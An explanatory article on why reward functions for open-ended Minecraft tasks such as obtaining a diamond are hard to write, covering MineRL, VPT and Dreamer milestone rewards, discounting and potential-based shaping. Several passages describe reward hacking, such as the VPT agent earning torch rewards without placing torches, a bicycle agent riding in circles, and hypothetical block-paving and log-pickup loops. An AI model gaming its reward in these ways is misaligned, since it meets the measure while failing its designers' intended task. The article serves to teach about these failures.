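# Specifying rewards in open-ended games: why tasks such as mining a diamond in Minecraft are hard to write down

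## What is a reward function, and why study it in a sandbox game?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a number after each action. The training procedure adjusts the agent to increase the total of these numbers, which are computed by a separate program called the reward function. In plain reinforcement learning, the reward function is the training procedure's only source of information about what the designers want.

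Researchers call the job of writing that program reward specification. For chess it is nearly trivial, because the program can give one point for a win and nothing for a loss. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to do it well. A good deal of the research on those tasks uses Minecraft, a video game in which players mine and build with cubes. Minecraft is a sandbox game, which means it has an open world and no single fixed goal, so players choose what to do.

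### Observation, action, reward

A person playing Minecraft sees a tree on the screen, holds down the left mouse button, and sees the trunk start to crack. An agent goes through the same cycle in small fixed steps. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, a project at the AI company OpenAI, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) gave their agent roughly the controls that a person has. Twenty times a second, the agent received the picture on the screen, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, and chose keys and mouse movements. The picture is the observation, and the keys and mouse movements are the action.

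In software, the agent interacts with the game through a short loop. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2019) shows it in about ten lines of code. A reset command puts the agent into a world and returns the first observation. The agent then picks an action and passes it to a step command, which advances the game and returns the next observation, the reward, a flag for whether play has ended, and some diagnostic information. This repeats until the flag is true. One run from reset to end is called an episode.

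Their sample code picks actions at random. A trained agent instead uses a policy, which is a rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed so far. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in observations and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. After training, the policy needs only observations, so the reward function can be deleted, but the effects of any errors in it remain in the network.

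The agent's target is the total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. This total is the return. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, whose agent Dreamer learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without any human recordings, write the return from step $t$ onwards as

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau} r_{t+\tau}$$

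Here $r_{t+\tau}$ is the reward that arrives $\tau$ steps later, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. They use 0.997. Minecraft runs at twenty steps a second, so a reward 231 steps away, less than twelve seconds of play, counts for half as much as an immediate one, and a reward one minute away counts for about 3 percent. For a diamond twenty minutes, or 24,000 steps, away, the discount is $0.997^{24000}$, about $5 \times 10^{-32}$. When the agent is choosing whether to chop its first tree, that diamond adds practically nothing to the return, and designers commonly reward items collected along the way as well.

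### Minecraft as an agent meets it

Minecraft generates a new world for each episode, with its own forests, deserts, mountains and caves. An agent therefore cannot succeed by memorising a route, as Danijar Hafner, Dreamer's lead developer, points out in Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*. Nearly everything is made of blocks. The player can break a block, pick up what it yields, and place it somewhere else. The player can also craft new items by laying out ingredients on a small grid. A person does this by dragging items with the mouse, and so did the agent that Baker and colleagues trained. The MineRL competition made crafting easier by offering "craft this item" as a single action.

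The player also has health and can lose it by falling, drowning or meeting monsters. Experimenters choose what happens when an agent dies. In the MineRL competition, an episode ended when the agent died, when it got a diamond, or after fifteen minutes. Dreamer's episodes ended at death or after thirty minutes. Baker and colleagues let play continue after death: the agent dropped everything it carried and reappeared near where it had started, as a human player would. Under the first two rules, an agent that dies misses all the reward it could still have earned, so dying lowers its return even without an explicit penalty. Under the third, it loses its inventory and the time needed to rebuild it. The same reward function can therefore give an agent different reasons to be careful, depending on the rule for death.

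Minecraft has no required goal. Players can kill a dragon or ignore it. Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) state in *MineRL* that the game has "no single definable objective" and that players develop their own subgoals. *MineRL* counts 371 distinct items in the game's hierarchy of prerequisites, enough to occupy one player for several hundred hours.

They ran into this problem when collecting their data. They recorded volunteers on a public server and paid them in game currency, in proportion to the reward they earned on set tasks such as chopping wood. They knew of no reward function for Survival, the ordinary mode in which players start with nothing and do as they please, so they paid for time played to avoid imposing an artificial one.

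### From a log to a diamond

Researchers have favored obtaining a diamond over any other goal in this open world. This goal suits them because the game itself enforces a long chain of prerequisites.

A player starts with empty hands. Hitting a tree for about three seconds yields a log. The player turns logs into planks, and planks into sticks and a crafting table, a block that opens a larger crafting grid when placed on the ground. At the table, the player uses planks and sticks to make a wooden pickaxe, which is the first tool that can collect stone. Stone and sticks make a stone pickaxe, and more stone makes a furnace. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, which the furnace smelts into ingots. Ingots and sticks make an iron pickaxe, which the player needs to collect a diamond. Diamonds lie deep underground, where there are often lava and monsters, and Guss and colleagues estimate that iron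 is twenty times as common as diamond.

That makes twelve items from log to diamond. Baker and colleagues hired people to play and recorded how long proficient players needed for some of the steps:

| Item | Median time | Actions at 20 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 50 seconds | 970 |
| Wooden tools | 1.2 minutes | 1,390 |
| Stone tools | 2.3 minutes | 2,790 |
| Diamond pickaxe | more than 20 minutes | about 24,000 |

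The early steps are quick compared with the last ones. When Baker and colleagues asked players to make a diamond pickaxe, they made an iron pickaxe in 57 percent of episodes, found a diamond in 15 percent and made the diamond pickaxe in 12 percent.

Baker and colleagues reported twenty minutes as the time to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds and some more crafting. Hafner and colleagues later cited it as the time experienced players take to obtain diamonds, and so did Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, who also repeat the 24,000 actions. The median time to a first diamond may therefore be somewhat lower, but players still make many thousands of small decisions before obtaining the diamond, the only event that counts.

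### Goals a program can check, and goals it cannot

Getting a diamond is difficult, but checking whether the player has one is easy. The game keeps a list of what the player carries, and a one-line program can return 1 if the list includes a diamond and 0 otherwise. The program needs no information about trees, furnaces or lava.

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) includes a task in which the agent starts in a village with building materials. It must build itself a new house in the same style as the other houses, without damaging the village. The game holds the position and type of every block, but it has no rule for which arrangements of blocks count as a house in the right style. A program can do part of this job, since the MineRL recordings carry automatic markers for moments when a player has built a "house-like structure".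 It is harder to write a test for whether the house belongs in this particular village, though a person who has looked around the village can usually tell at a glance.

A task of this sort is called a fuzzy task, meaning that people can judge it when they see it but it is hard to write a program that checks it. The term comes from the BASALT competitions. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), a retrospective on the second competition, describes their tasks as having "hard-to-specify reward functions". *BEDD* (2023), which presents a dataset from the same competitions, makes the same distinction and gives collecting diamonds as an example of a task that a program can check.

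How hard a task is to do has little to do with how hard it is to check. Baker and colleagues also asked their players to build a basic house from dirt, wood and sand, and gave them ten minutes. Building some sort of house is much easier for a person than mining a diamond, but it is harder to write a reward function for.

Three terms describe what can go wrong between the designers' wishes and the agent's behaviour.

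The *intended task* is what the designers want done, whether or not anyone has written it down. For the village house, it includes conditions the designers would think to mention only after seeing an agent violate them.

A *proxy reward* is a measurable reward that designers use in place of the intended task. Counting the wooden blocks an agent has placed in the village would be a crude proxy for building a house there.

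*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, is getting high reward without accomplishing the intended task. Under the block-counting proxy, an agent could earn a large return by paving the village square with planks, without building any walls.

Shah and colleagues expect any hand-coded reward in a realistic setting to be a rough proxy at best. They attribute this to the fact that training treats the reward function as the definition of correct behaviour in every possible situation, though its designers had only some of those situations in mind when they wrote it. On this view, it would be better to treat a written reward as evidence of what its designers wanted, which may be wrong or incomplete, and to let them supply other evidence too, such as recordings of people doing the task or judgements about which of two attempts is better.

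Reward functions are still useful where good ones exist. In its summary of the VPT project, OpenAI calls reinforcement learning a potentially powerful way to get performance beyond the human level "when it is possible to specify a reward function". That isn't possible for the village house, at least for now, but it appears to be possible for the diamond.

### How Minecraft became a research platform

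Minecraft entered AI research in earnest through Project Malmo, which Katja Hofmann and colleagues built at Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, England. Hofmann was frustrated with the simpler games researchers were using and wanted "this very open world", according to Microsoft's 2016 launch article, *Project Malmo*. Malmo consists of a modification to the game and code that lets an agent sense and act in it. *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016) presents it as a base for experiments ranging from navigation and survival to collaboration. Microsoft opened the code to everyone in July 2016 (Linn, 2016, *Researchers use Minecraft for AI research*).

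At the launch, five Microsoft researchers in New York had the modest goal of getting a character to climb a hill, with small rewards for progress. Much of the work that followed also kept to toy problems, often on small closed maps or with movement in only two dimensions. Guss and colleagues built MineRL to move beyond such problems. It added standard tasks to Malmo, along with more than 500 hours of recorded human play, which contain about 60 million pairs of a game state and the action a player took in it. Competitions on the diamond task used MineRL in 2019, 2020 and 2021. BASALT, a sister competition with four tasks and no reward functions, joined them in 2021.

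The open world matters here because simpler games have scores and rules that guide an agent towards the goal. Researchers had usually tested agents on Atari 2600 arcade games, which keep a score that can serve as the reward. In many of these games, an agent that plays badly also gets stuck or dies, so it can only keep seeing new things by playing well. Shah and colleagues cite experiments in which agents driven purely by curiosity, with no access to the score, still tended to score highly.

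A second example involves a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. Researchers replaced a reward learned from demonstrations with a constant, so the robot received the same reward at every step whatever it did. The robot still reached about a third of an expert's score, because staying upright long enough to keep collecting the reward is a large part of hopping well.

Both results complicate testing new ways of telling an agent what to do. A method can fail to convey the goal at all and still score reasonably well, because the environment supplies the goal instead. Minecraft provides much less of this help. A curious agent might explore many villages, and a cautious one might survive in a village for a long time, but neither would have any reason to build a house.

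## Why is one reward for the diamond not enough, and what is paid instead?

The obvious reward function for the diamond task returns 1 when the first diamond enters the inventory and 0 at every other step. Such a reward is called sparse because it is almost always zero. It fits the intended task exactly, but an agent that starts from random play and trains on this reward alone will almost certainly never receive the 1, so it will have nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore add milestone rewards for items on the way to the diamond, such as the first log or the first pickaxe. They have to choose the items and the amounts by hand, and three well-known Minecraft projects made quite different choices.

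### Learning from zeros

Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that turned out better than expected. In Dreamer, as Hafner and colleagues set out the method, the change that one action causes in the policy is proportional to

$$\left(R_t - v(s_t)\right)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $R_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, and $v(s_t)$ is a separate network's prediction of that return from the situation $s_t$. The remaining factor is the direction in which to shift the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the chosen action $a_t$ more probable. If no reward ever arrives, the return is zero and the prediction settles at zero. Their difference is then zero whatever the agent did, so training gets no signal about which actions are better.

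In principle, the agent could still get a diamond by luck. Baker and colleagues work out the odds for the first log, with the agent already facing a tree. With ordinary controls, it has to hold the attack button for 60 consecutive steps. A policy with a 50% chance of pressing the button at each step does this with probability $(1/2)^{60}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-19}$. At twenty steps a second, getting the first log would take 3.7 billion years on average, while the project's main reinforcement learning run covered about 27 years of play.

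A log is only the first of the twelve items. In preliminary tests on MineRL's separate wood-chopping task, Guss and colleagues found that people scored 64 on average and reinforcement learning agents less than 4.

Many training methods give the agent a small bonus for acting unpredictably, so that it keeps trying things while all actions look equally good. Baker and colleagues consider this effective when there are few situations and actions or when rewards come often, but infeasible for the diamond pickaxe, because random key presses almost never lead anywhere new.

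### A reward too far away to count

Suppose the agent has somehow got as far as an iron pickaxe and needs only to find a diamond. Human players often take more than 10,000 actions over this step alone. Baker and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, which halves the value of a reward for every 693 steps of delay, or about 35 seconds. Over 10,000 steps, the fraction that remains is

$$0.999^{10000} \approx 0.000045$$

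so a diamond worth 1 adds less than 0.00005 to the return at the moment when the agent should start looking for it.

Designers could offset the discount by raising the diamond's reward from 1 to 22,000. They could also raise the discount factor to 0.9999, so that a reward 10,000 steps away keeps 37 percent of its value. Neither change helps an agent that has never obtained a diamond, because it has never received the reward. Milestone rewards address both problems, as long as the agent can reach the first milestone by chance and each later one from the one before.

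### Three sets of payments

The table lists the rewards used in the MineRL competitions, the VPT project and Dreamer. MineRL and Dreamer reward only the first item of each kind in an episode, while VPT rewards every item up to a limit.

| Item | MineRL | VPT | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1/8 each, up to 8 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 1/20 each, up to 20 | 1 |
| Stick | 4 | 1/16 each, up to 16 | 1 |
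| Crafting table | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 16 | 1/11 each, up to 11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | – | 2/5 each, up to 5 | – |
| Torch | – | 1/8 each, up to 16 | – |
| Iron ore | 64 | 4/3 each, up to 3 | 1 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 4/3 each, up to 3 | 1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 4 | 1 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 8/3 each, no limit | 1 |
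| Diamond pickaxe | – | 8 each, no limit | – |
| Health | – | – | −0.01 per heart lost, +0.01 per heart regained |
| Total, with one diamond | 1,571 | 26.7 | 12 |

The last row assumes that the agent collects the full quantity of every item before the diamond, makes no diamond pickaxe, and has no net loss of health. The diamond accounts for 65 percent of the total reward in MineRL, 10 percent in VPT and 8 percent in Dreamer, although all three teams wanted the agent to find diamonds.

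### MineRL: doubling at each step

*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the rule behind the first column. The reward starts at 1 and doubles with each step, except at the diamond, where it quadruples. The actual list, in the MineRL documentation, departs from this rule in two places, giving 4 for both sticks and the crafting table and 32 for both the stone pickaxe and the furnace. A variant of the task adds one more item after the diamond, a diamond shovel worth 2,048.

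The competition also used these numbers for scoring, adding up the milestone rewards in an episode. An agent that made everything up to the stone pickaxe and the furnace scored 99. One that got as far as an iron pickaxe scored 547, about five and a half times as much. This favours agents that occasionally get far over agents that reliably get halfway, which is presumably what the organisers of a diamond competition want.

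Doubling the reward also offsets a little of the discounting. With a discount factor of 0.999, a doubled reward makes up for a delay of 693 steps. The reward for the diamond is four times the reward for the iron pickaxe, which makes up for 1,386 steps, but human players often need 10,000 or more to get from the pickaxe to the diamond.

The agent needs several logs to make a crafting table, sticks and a pickaxe, but it earns a reward only for the first item of each kind, so the later logs earn nothing. *SEIHAI* (2021), which describes an entry to the competition, lists this among the difficulties of the task. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes a variant that rewards the agent for each needed item until it has the required amount. This is an example of reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to a task so that an agent learns it faster. The organisers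 kept the original list of rewards for first items, and *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022) still describes a reward each time the agent gets the next item on it.

### VPT: working backward from the pickaxe

Baker and colleagues wanted their agent to make a diamond pickaxe, and they wrote the reward function by working backward through the recipes. They started with the diamond pickaxe, then added the three diamonds and two sticks it is made from, the iron pickaxe needed to mine diamonds, and so on down to logs. They estimated roughly how many of each item a human player would gather along the way, and rewarded the agent up to that number. For cobblestone the number was eleven, enough for a stone pickaxe, which takes three, and a furnace, which takes eight.

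The rewards also cover items that the recipes do not strictly require. Coal is fuel for smelting iron and an ingredient in torches, which make it easier to see underground and stop monsters from appearing. The listed items take five logs to craft, but the agent could earn rewards for eight, since spare wood can be burned as fuel or used to replace a lost crafting table.

The items are grouped into four tiers, roughly by how late in the game a player gets them. Wooden and stone items have a base reward of 1, items that need coal have 2, items that need iron have 4, and the diamond tier has 8. Baker and colleagues divided the base reward by the quantity on the list to get the reward for a single item. For example, three iron ores share a base reward of 4, so the agent gets 4/3 for each. Without this division, the agent would get twenty times as much for twenty planks as for the one crafting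 table, and it might keep making planks and never build the table. An earlier version of the reward had no tiers and gave a total of 1 for the full quantity of each item.

The sums are easy to check. At full quantity, the eight kinds of wooden and stone items pay 1 each, coal and torches pay 2 each, and iron ore, iron ingots and the iron pickaxe pay 4 each:

$$8 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 + 3 \times 4 = 24$$

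Three diamonds add 8 and a diamond pickaxe adds another 8, bringing the total to 40. The total reward for an episode can be higher, because Baker and colleagues put no limit on the number of diamonds and diamond pickaxes rewarded. They wanted the agent to keep going after its first success.

Their best agent, which had learned from videos of human players before any reinforcement learning, reached an average reward of about 25 per episode. Collecting every reward up to the iron pickaxe gives 24, but the agent failed to make an iron pickaxe in nearly a fifth of episodes, and each of those fell at least 4 points short of 24. The rewards before the diamond therefore averaged at most a little over 23, and the rest must have come from diamonds and diamond pickaxes. The agent got a diamond in fewer than one episode in five, so it must have got two or three on average in those episodes.

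If the same calculation leaves out coal and torches, the agent would need about ten diamonds in each of those ten-minute episodes, which is hardly believable. So it must have mined coal and crafted torches fairly regularly. Yet Baker and colleagues report that it rarely placed the torches, rarely burned coal when smelting, and rarely collected the extra logs. They explain that they based these rewards on "human expectations on what would be useful" and did not adjust them to how a trained agent behaves. The torches are a mild example of a proxy reward that an agent can earn without serving the reward's purpose. The designers wanted light in the mine, but the reward function counted torches in the inventory, so the agent could earn the full 2 points without placing them.

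Baker and colleagues trained an agent on this same list of rewards starting from random play, and it received almost no reward. It occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves, an inefficient method that needs neither logs nor planks, but it never learned to collect logs reliably. Rewarding milestones only helps once the agent can reach the first one, and here the agent needed human recordings to do that.

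Later milestones were also still thousands of actions apart. Baker and colleagues add that their reward could be "deceptive", because the quickest way to earn one reward can make the next one harder to get. Once the agent has made a wooden pickaxe at the crafting table, the fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the table behind. But the agent needs a crafting table again to make the stone pickaxe. A good player spends a few seconds picking the table up first, which delays the reward for cobblestone. An agent that has learned to dig immediately earns that reward sooner, but is then underground without a table to make the stone pickaxe.

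### Dreamer: one point per milestone

Hafner and colleagues took their twelve milestones from the MineRL competition but dropped the doubling of rewards. Each milestone gives a reward of 1, once per episode. They chose equal rewards for convenience, because the return is then roughly the number of milestones the agent reached.

When the agent can earn a reward only once, the screen may not show whether that reward is still available. Picking up a log earns 1 the first time and 0 the second, and the screen can look the same both times. Hafner and colleagues therefore gave the agent the picture, its current inventory, and the largest number of each item it had held so far in the episode. From these maximums it can work out which rewards remain.

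Hafner and colleagues also subtracted 0.01 for each heart of health lost and added 0.01 for each heart regained. A player has ten hearts, so losing all of them subtracts 0.1, a tenth of the reward for one milestone. The software's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Diamond Env*, instead applies the 0.01 to each health point, or half a heart, which would double the penalty. Gains and losses cancel, so the agent cannot increase its total reward by getting hurt and healing. They did not test whether the health rewards helped.

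#### An episode that ended too soon

While preparing their environment, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues had people play the task by hand and found a mistake in the older MineRL software. They describe it in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), the version of their work published in Nature. When a player breaks diamond ore, the diamond sometimes goes straight into the inventory and sometimes drops to the ground, where the player has to pick it up. The older environment ended the episode as soon as the ore broke, so many successful episodes stopped with the diamond on the ground and no reward for it.

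An agent could thus do everything right for fifteen minutes and receive nothing for the last step, which was worth 1,024 of the 1,571 points in the competition's scoring. Breaking diamond ore would have earned the agent a reward only some of the time. Hafner and colleagues removed the rule.

The reward itself was correct, since it was given for having a diamond in the inventory. The mistake was in a separate line of code that set when to stop, which counted breaking the ore as having the diamond. Whoever specifies a task has to get both the reward and the stopping condition right, even for a goal as easy to check as this one.

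#### How Dreamer learns

Dreamer trains three neural networks together. The world model compresses each observation into a short code and learns to predict, from that code and an action, the next code, the next reward and whether the episode will continue. It also learns to reconstruct the original picture from the code, which keeps the code from losing what is on the screen. The actor, or policy, chooses actions. The critic estimates the return from a given situation.

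The actor and the critic train on short sequences that the world model generates. Each sequence is 16 steps long, less than a second of play, and the critic estimates all reward after that. The agent can still learn long plans because value spreads backward. Once the critic has learned that standing in front of iron ore with a stone pickaxe has a value of nearly 1, situations a few steps earlier gain value too, then the ones before those, with a little lost to discounting each time.

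This design suits sparse rewards because the world model learns from every frame, including the great majority with zero reward. Hafner and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks from various domains by blocking one source of learning at a time. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstructing observations and much less on predicting rewards and values, whereas many earlier methods relied more on those predictions.

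Dreamer also rescales returns to a standard size, so that the same settings work for games with very different scores. When an agent has earned almost no reward, rescaling would amplify meaningless differences between episodes until they were as large as real ones. Dreamer therefore shrinks large returns but leaves small ones unchanged. While rewards are rare, its bonus for unpredictable actions outweighs the returns, so the agent keeps exploring.

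#### What it achieved

Hafner and colleagues ran the training ten times, for 100 million steps each, or about 58 days of play at normal speed. Every run found at least one diamond. According to the project's web page, *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, the first diamond came at 30 million steps, or 17 days of play. Each run took about nine days on a single graphics processor, and the team used the same settings as for more than 150 other tasks.

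They gave three established algorithms the same reward and the same number of steps:

| Algorithm | Average return | Found a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 9.1 | in every run |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | never |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | never |
| PPO | 5.1 | never |

Some of these competitors got as far as the iron pickaxe, the eleventh milestone. The reward function was the same in all four cases, so a good list of milestones is evidently not enough without a good way of learning from it.

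Every Dreamer run found a diamond over 58 days of play. But according to the preprint, only 0.4 percent of episodes contained a diamond at the end of training. That is one episode in 250, or up to 125 hours of play per diamond, since an episode can last thirty minutes. Hafner and colleagues call this a challenge for future research.

The reward may be part of the reason. Diamonds at this rate contribute 0.004 to an average return of 9.1, so an agent that stopped finding them would score almost the same. Under MineRL's rewards, the same diamonds would contribute about 4 points per episode. After the iron pickaxe, the diamond is the only milestone left, and with a discount factor of 0.997 the agent has almost no incentive to search until one is close. This is a guess, because the team did not test whether different rewards would have raised the rate. The web page does note that the agent has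 no incentive to collect a second diamond, since only the first in an episode earns a reward.

#### How much help it had

Dreamer used no recordings of human play, which makes it the best case so far for a hand-written reward on this task. But it did have other help, most importantly in getting the first log. Hafner and colleagues calculated that a policy choosing at random among 25 actions would break a wood block in front of it with probability $(1/25)^{400}$, or about $10^{-560}$. Their figure of 400 steps looks too high, since Baker and colleagues put the time for a log at 60 steps, but even 60 steps gives a probability of only about $10^{-84}$. The team therefore changed the game so that blocks broke within a few steps. They argue that holding down a button for a long time is not what makes Minecraft interesting for AI research. That seems fair, but their result therefore does not show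 an agent getting past the obstacle that stopped Baker and colleagues' agent when it started from random play.

Crafting was also easier, because the Dreamer experiment used the MineRL competition's crafting system, in which making an item takes a single action. Of Dreamer's 25 actions, 13 are for crafting, placing, equipping or smelting something on the way to the diamond. They include making a furnace but not a boat or a sword. The designers therefore built their knowledge of the route into both the milestones and the set of actions.

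None of this diminishes what Dreamer learned. In each new world, Dreamer had to find trees, cross lakes and mountains, dig to the right depth and stay alive, using low-resolution pictures and a few readings such as health and hunger. But the task was one whose steps people already knew and could list in order.

### Where agents stand on the diamond

Success rates from different projects are hard to compare because the projects allowed different controls, time limits and kinds of help. According to Baker and colleagues, earlier agents had found diamonds in about 0.1 percent of fifteen-minute episodes, always with simplified controls. Their own agent used a mouse and keyboard and found one in almost 20 percent of ten-minute episodes, about as often as the players they hired did in the same time. This result depended on a large collection of human play, and the agent trained on far more hardware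 than Dreamer.

Voyager, an agent from 2023, reached items at a similar depth in the game's tech tree by having a language model call ready-made scripts. One script finds and mines a named material within 32 metres. Most of what Dreamer had to learn was therefore already in the software Voyager used.

In September 2025, Hafner and colleagues reported results for Dreamer 4, which learned the task without playing the game during training. It built a world model from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, then practised inside that model. In testing, it played 1,000 sixty-minute episodes of the real game with mouse and keyboard. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. An agent built by fine-tuning a general model of images and text on the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent. Before reinforcement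 learning, VPT's agent usually got no further than sticks.

Dreamer 4 still uses milestones, but in the form of 20 small tasks, such as mining a log, opening a furnace or using a stone pickaxe, each with its own reward of 0 or 1. The rewards came from events that the recording software had logged. During the test, the researchers gave the agent a fixed sequence of these tasks that led to the diamond. The agent had to learn how to carry out each task, but people still chose the tasks and their order.

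## When do payments for intermediate steps change the best behaviour?

Milestone rewards help an agent learn, but they also change the total reward it is trained to maximise. If a designer wants a diamond but also rewards logs, planks and torches, the policy with the highest return need not be the one most likely to find a diamond.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016) illustrates the same mistake with a short row of squares in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step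 back still loses 1, so stepping forward and back gains 1 point. Without discounting, the agent can repeat this forever and earn more than it would by reaching the goal.

### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a form of bonus that cannot cause this. The designer gives every state $s$ of the game a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which can be any rough measure of progress. When the agent takes action $a$ and moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

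$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Adding $F$ leaves the best policies exactly as they were, whatever potential the designer chooses.

In the row of squares, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still give 3 points for a step forward, but a step back now loses 3. An agent that goes forward and back loses 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added anything.

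To see why this works in general, add up the bonuses along a path of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first bonus contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ and the second contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The two $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ terms cancel, as do the later intermediate terms, so only the first and last terms remain. As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero and leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that start therefore shifts by the same amount, and the differences between policies' returns stay the same. As Klassen points out, the bonuses therefore also preserve nearly optimal policies.

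If an episode ends after $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is left over, and the agent can influence it. The designer can remove this term by setting the potential to zero once the episode is over, so that the last step takes back whatever potential the agent still has. If the term is left in, with a discount factor of 0.999 and an episode of 12,000 steps, it hardly matters at the start because it is discounted to about 0.000006 of its value. In the last few seconds, however, it would give the agent a reason to collect whatever raises the potential.

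Other forms of bonus can change the best policy. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other form may lead to worse policies unless the designer assumes something more about the game. A different bonus may do no harm in a particular game, but a designer who doesn't know the game's rules can't guarantee this. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that the proof of this converse relies on an assumption about the game's transitions. They also credit Porteus with an earlier version of the main result, from 1975, and Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending it to potentials that change over time. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies.

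The ideal potential would be the return that the best policy can still expect from each state. Nobody has that number before training, so designers estimate it. One of the test problems that Klassen describes resembles Minecraft's chain of items: an agent in a grid has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. With $n$ of these five subgoals done and an estimated $t$ steps to the goal, the potential was

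$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

so each flag raised it by $t/5$. A Minecraft designer could do the same with the twelve items from log to diamond.

These bonuses are safe because they shift the returns of all policies equally, but this also limits how much they can help. Suppose that only the diamond has a reward of its own and that neither of two policies ever finds one. Both policies have a return of zero without the bonuses, and they stay tied with them, even if one makes an iron pickaxe in every episode and the other wanders about. The bonuses do change the course of learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potential added to its value estimates. The potential thus works as a first guess about which situations are promising.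 If the learner never finds a diamond, training eventually corrects that guess to zero.

In MineRL, VPT and Dreamer, the agent keeps its milestone rewards even if it never gets a diamond. This gives it a lasting reason to make an iron pickaxe, but also means the rewards can change which policy is best.

### Picking up the same log again

A simple reward that none of the three projects used would give the agent 1 point for every log it picks up. In Minecraft, a player can place a log as a block, break it and pick it up again. If one round takes 70 steps, or three and a half seconds, an agent can collect about 170 points in a ten-minute episode without leaving the first tree, compared with 12 points for reaching all twelve of Dreamer's milestones.

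Now let the potential be the number of logs the agent holds. Without discounting, placing a log loses 1 point and picking it up again gains 1, so the loop earns nothing. With discounting, the total bonus over a whole round depends only on the round's length and on how many logs the agent holds at the start and end. The loop therefore earns exactly as much as standing still for the same time.

Discounting also means that the agent loses a little reward at every step while it holds a log, because $\gamma\Phi - \Phi$ is negative when the potential is positive and stays the same. At a discount factor of 0.999, picking up a log gives a reward of 0.999, and each later step takes away 0.001. The discounted sum of these losses is also 0.999.

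The number of logs held would still be a poor potential, because turning a log into planks lowers it and the agent loses a point for a correct step. This loss cannot change the best policy, but it can slow down an agent that has not yet learned what planks are for. A potential that counts the milestones reached so far avoids this.

#### Paying only once

Designers can also stop the loop by rewarding only the first log in each episode, as MineRL and Dreamer do. This is simpler, but the reward now depends on history, because the agent gets 1 point for a log only if it has not already held one in that episode.

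Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state. A once-per-episode reward is Markov only if the state includes a record of which rewards the agent has already earned. Hafner and colleagues provided such a record by including the inventory maximums in Dreamer's inputs.

With the record in the state, Dreamer's milestone rewards work much like a potential that counts milestones. Each new milestone raises the count by 1 and gives 1 point. Unlike with a potential, though, the agent never loses these points, either gradually or when the episode ends. Apart from discounting and the small health rewards, the best policy for Dreamer is therefore the one that reaches the most milestones on average. This does little harm here, because an agent needs the first eleven items anyway to get the diamond.

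### Sixteen torches or a diamond

VPT's list of rewards includes torches, which an agent does not need in order to get a diamond. The following situation is invented, but the rewards in it are VPT's. An agent has an iron pickaxe, coal and sticks, and the episode is about to end. It has time either to craft 16 torches, which is certain to work, or to dig in a promising spot, where it has a 20% chance of finding one diamond. The expected rewards are

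$$16 \times \tfrac{1}{8} = 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 \times \tfrac{8}{3} \approx 0.53$$

so the best policy under this reward function crafts torches that nobody will ever place. Digging would become the better choice only if the chance of a diamond were above 75%. The designers wanted diamond tools, and for that purpose the torches are worth nothing at this point.

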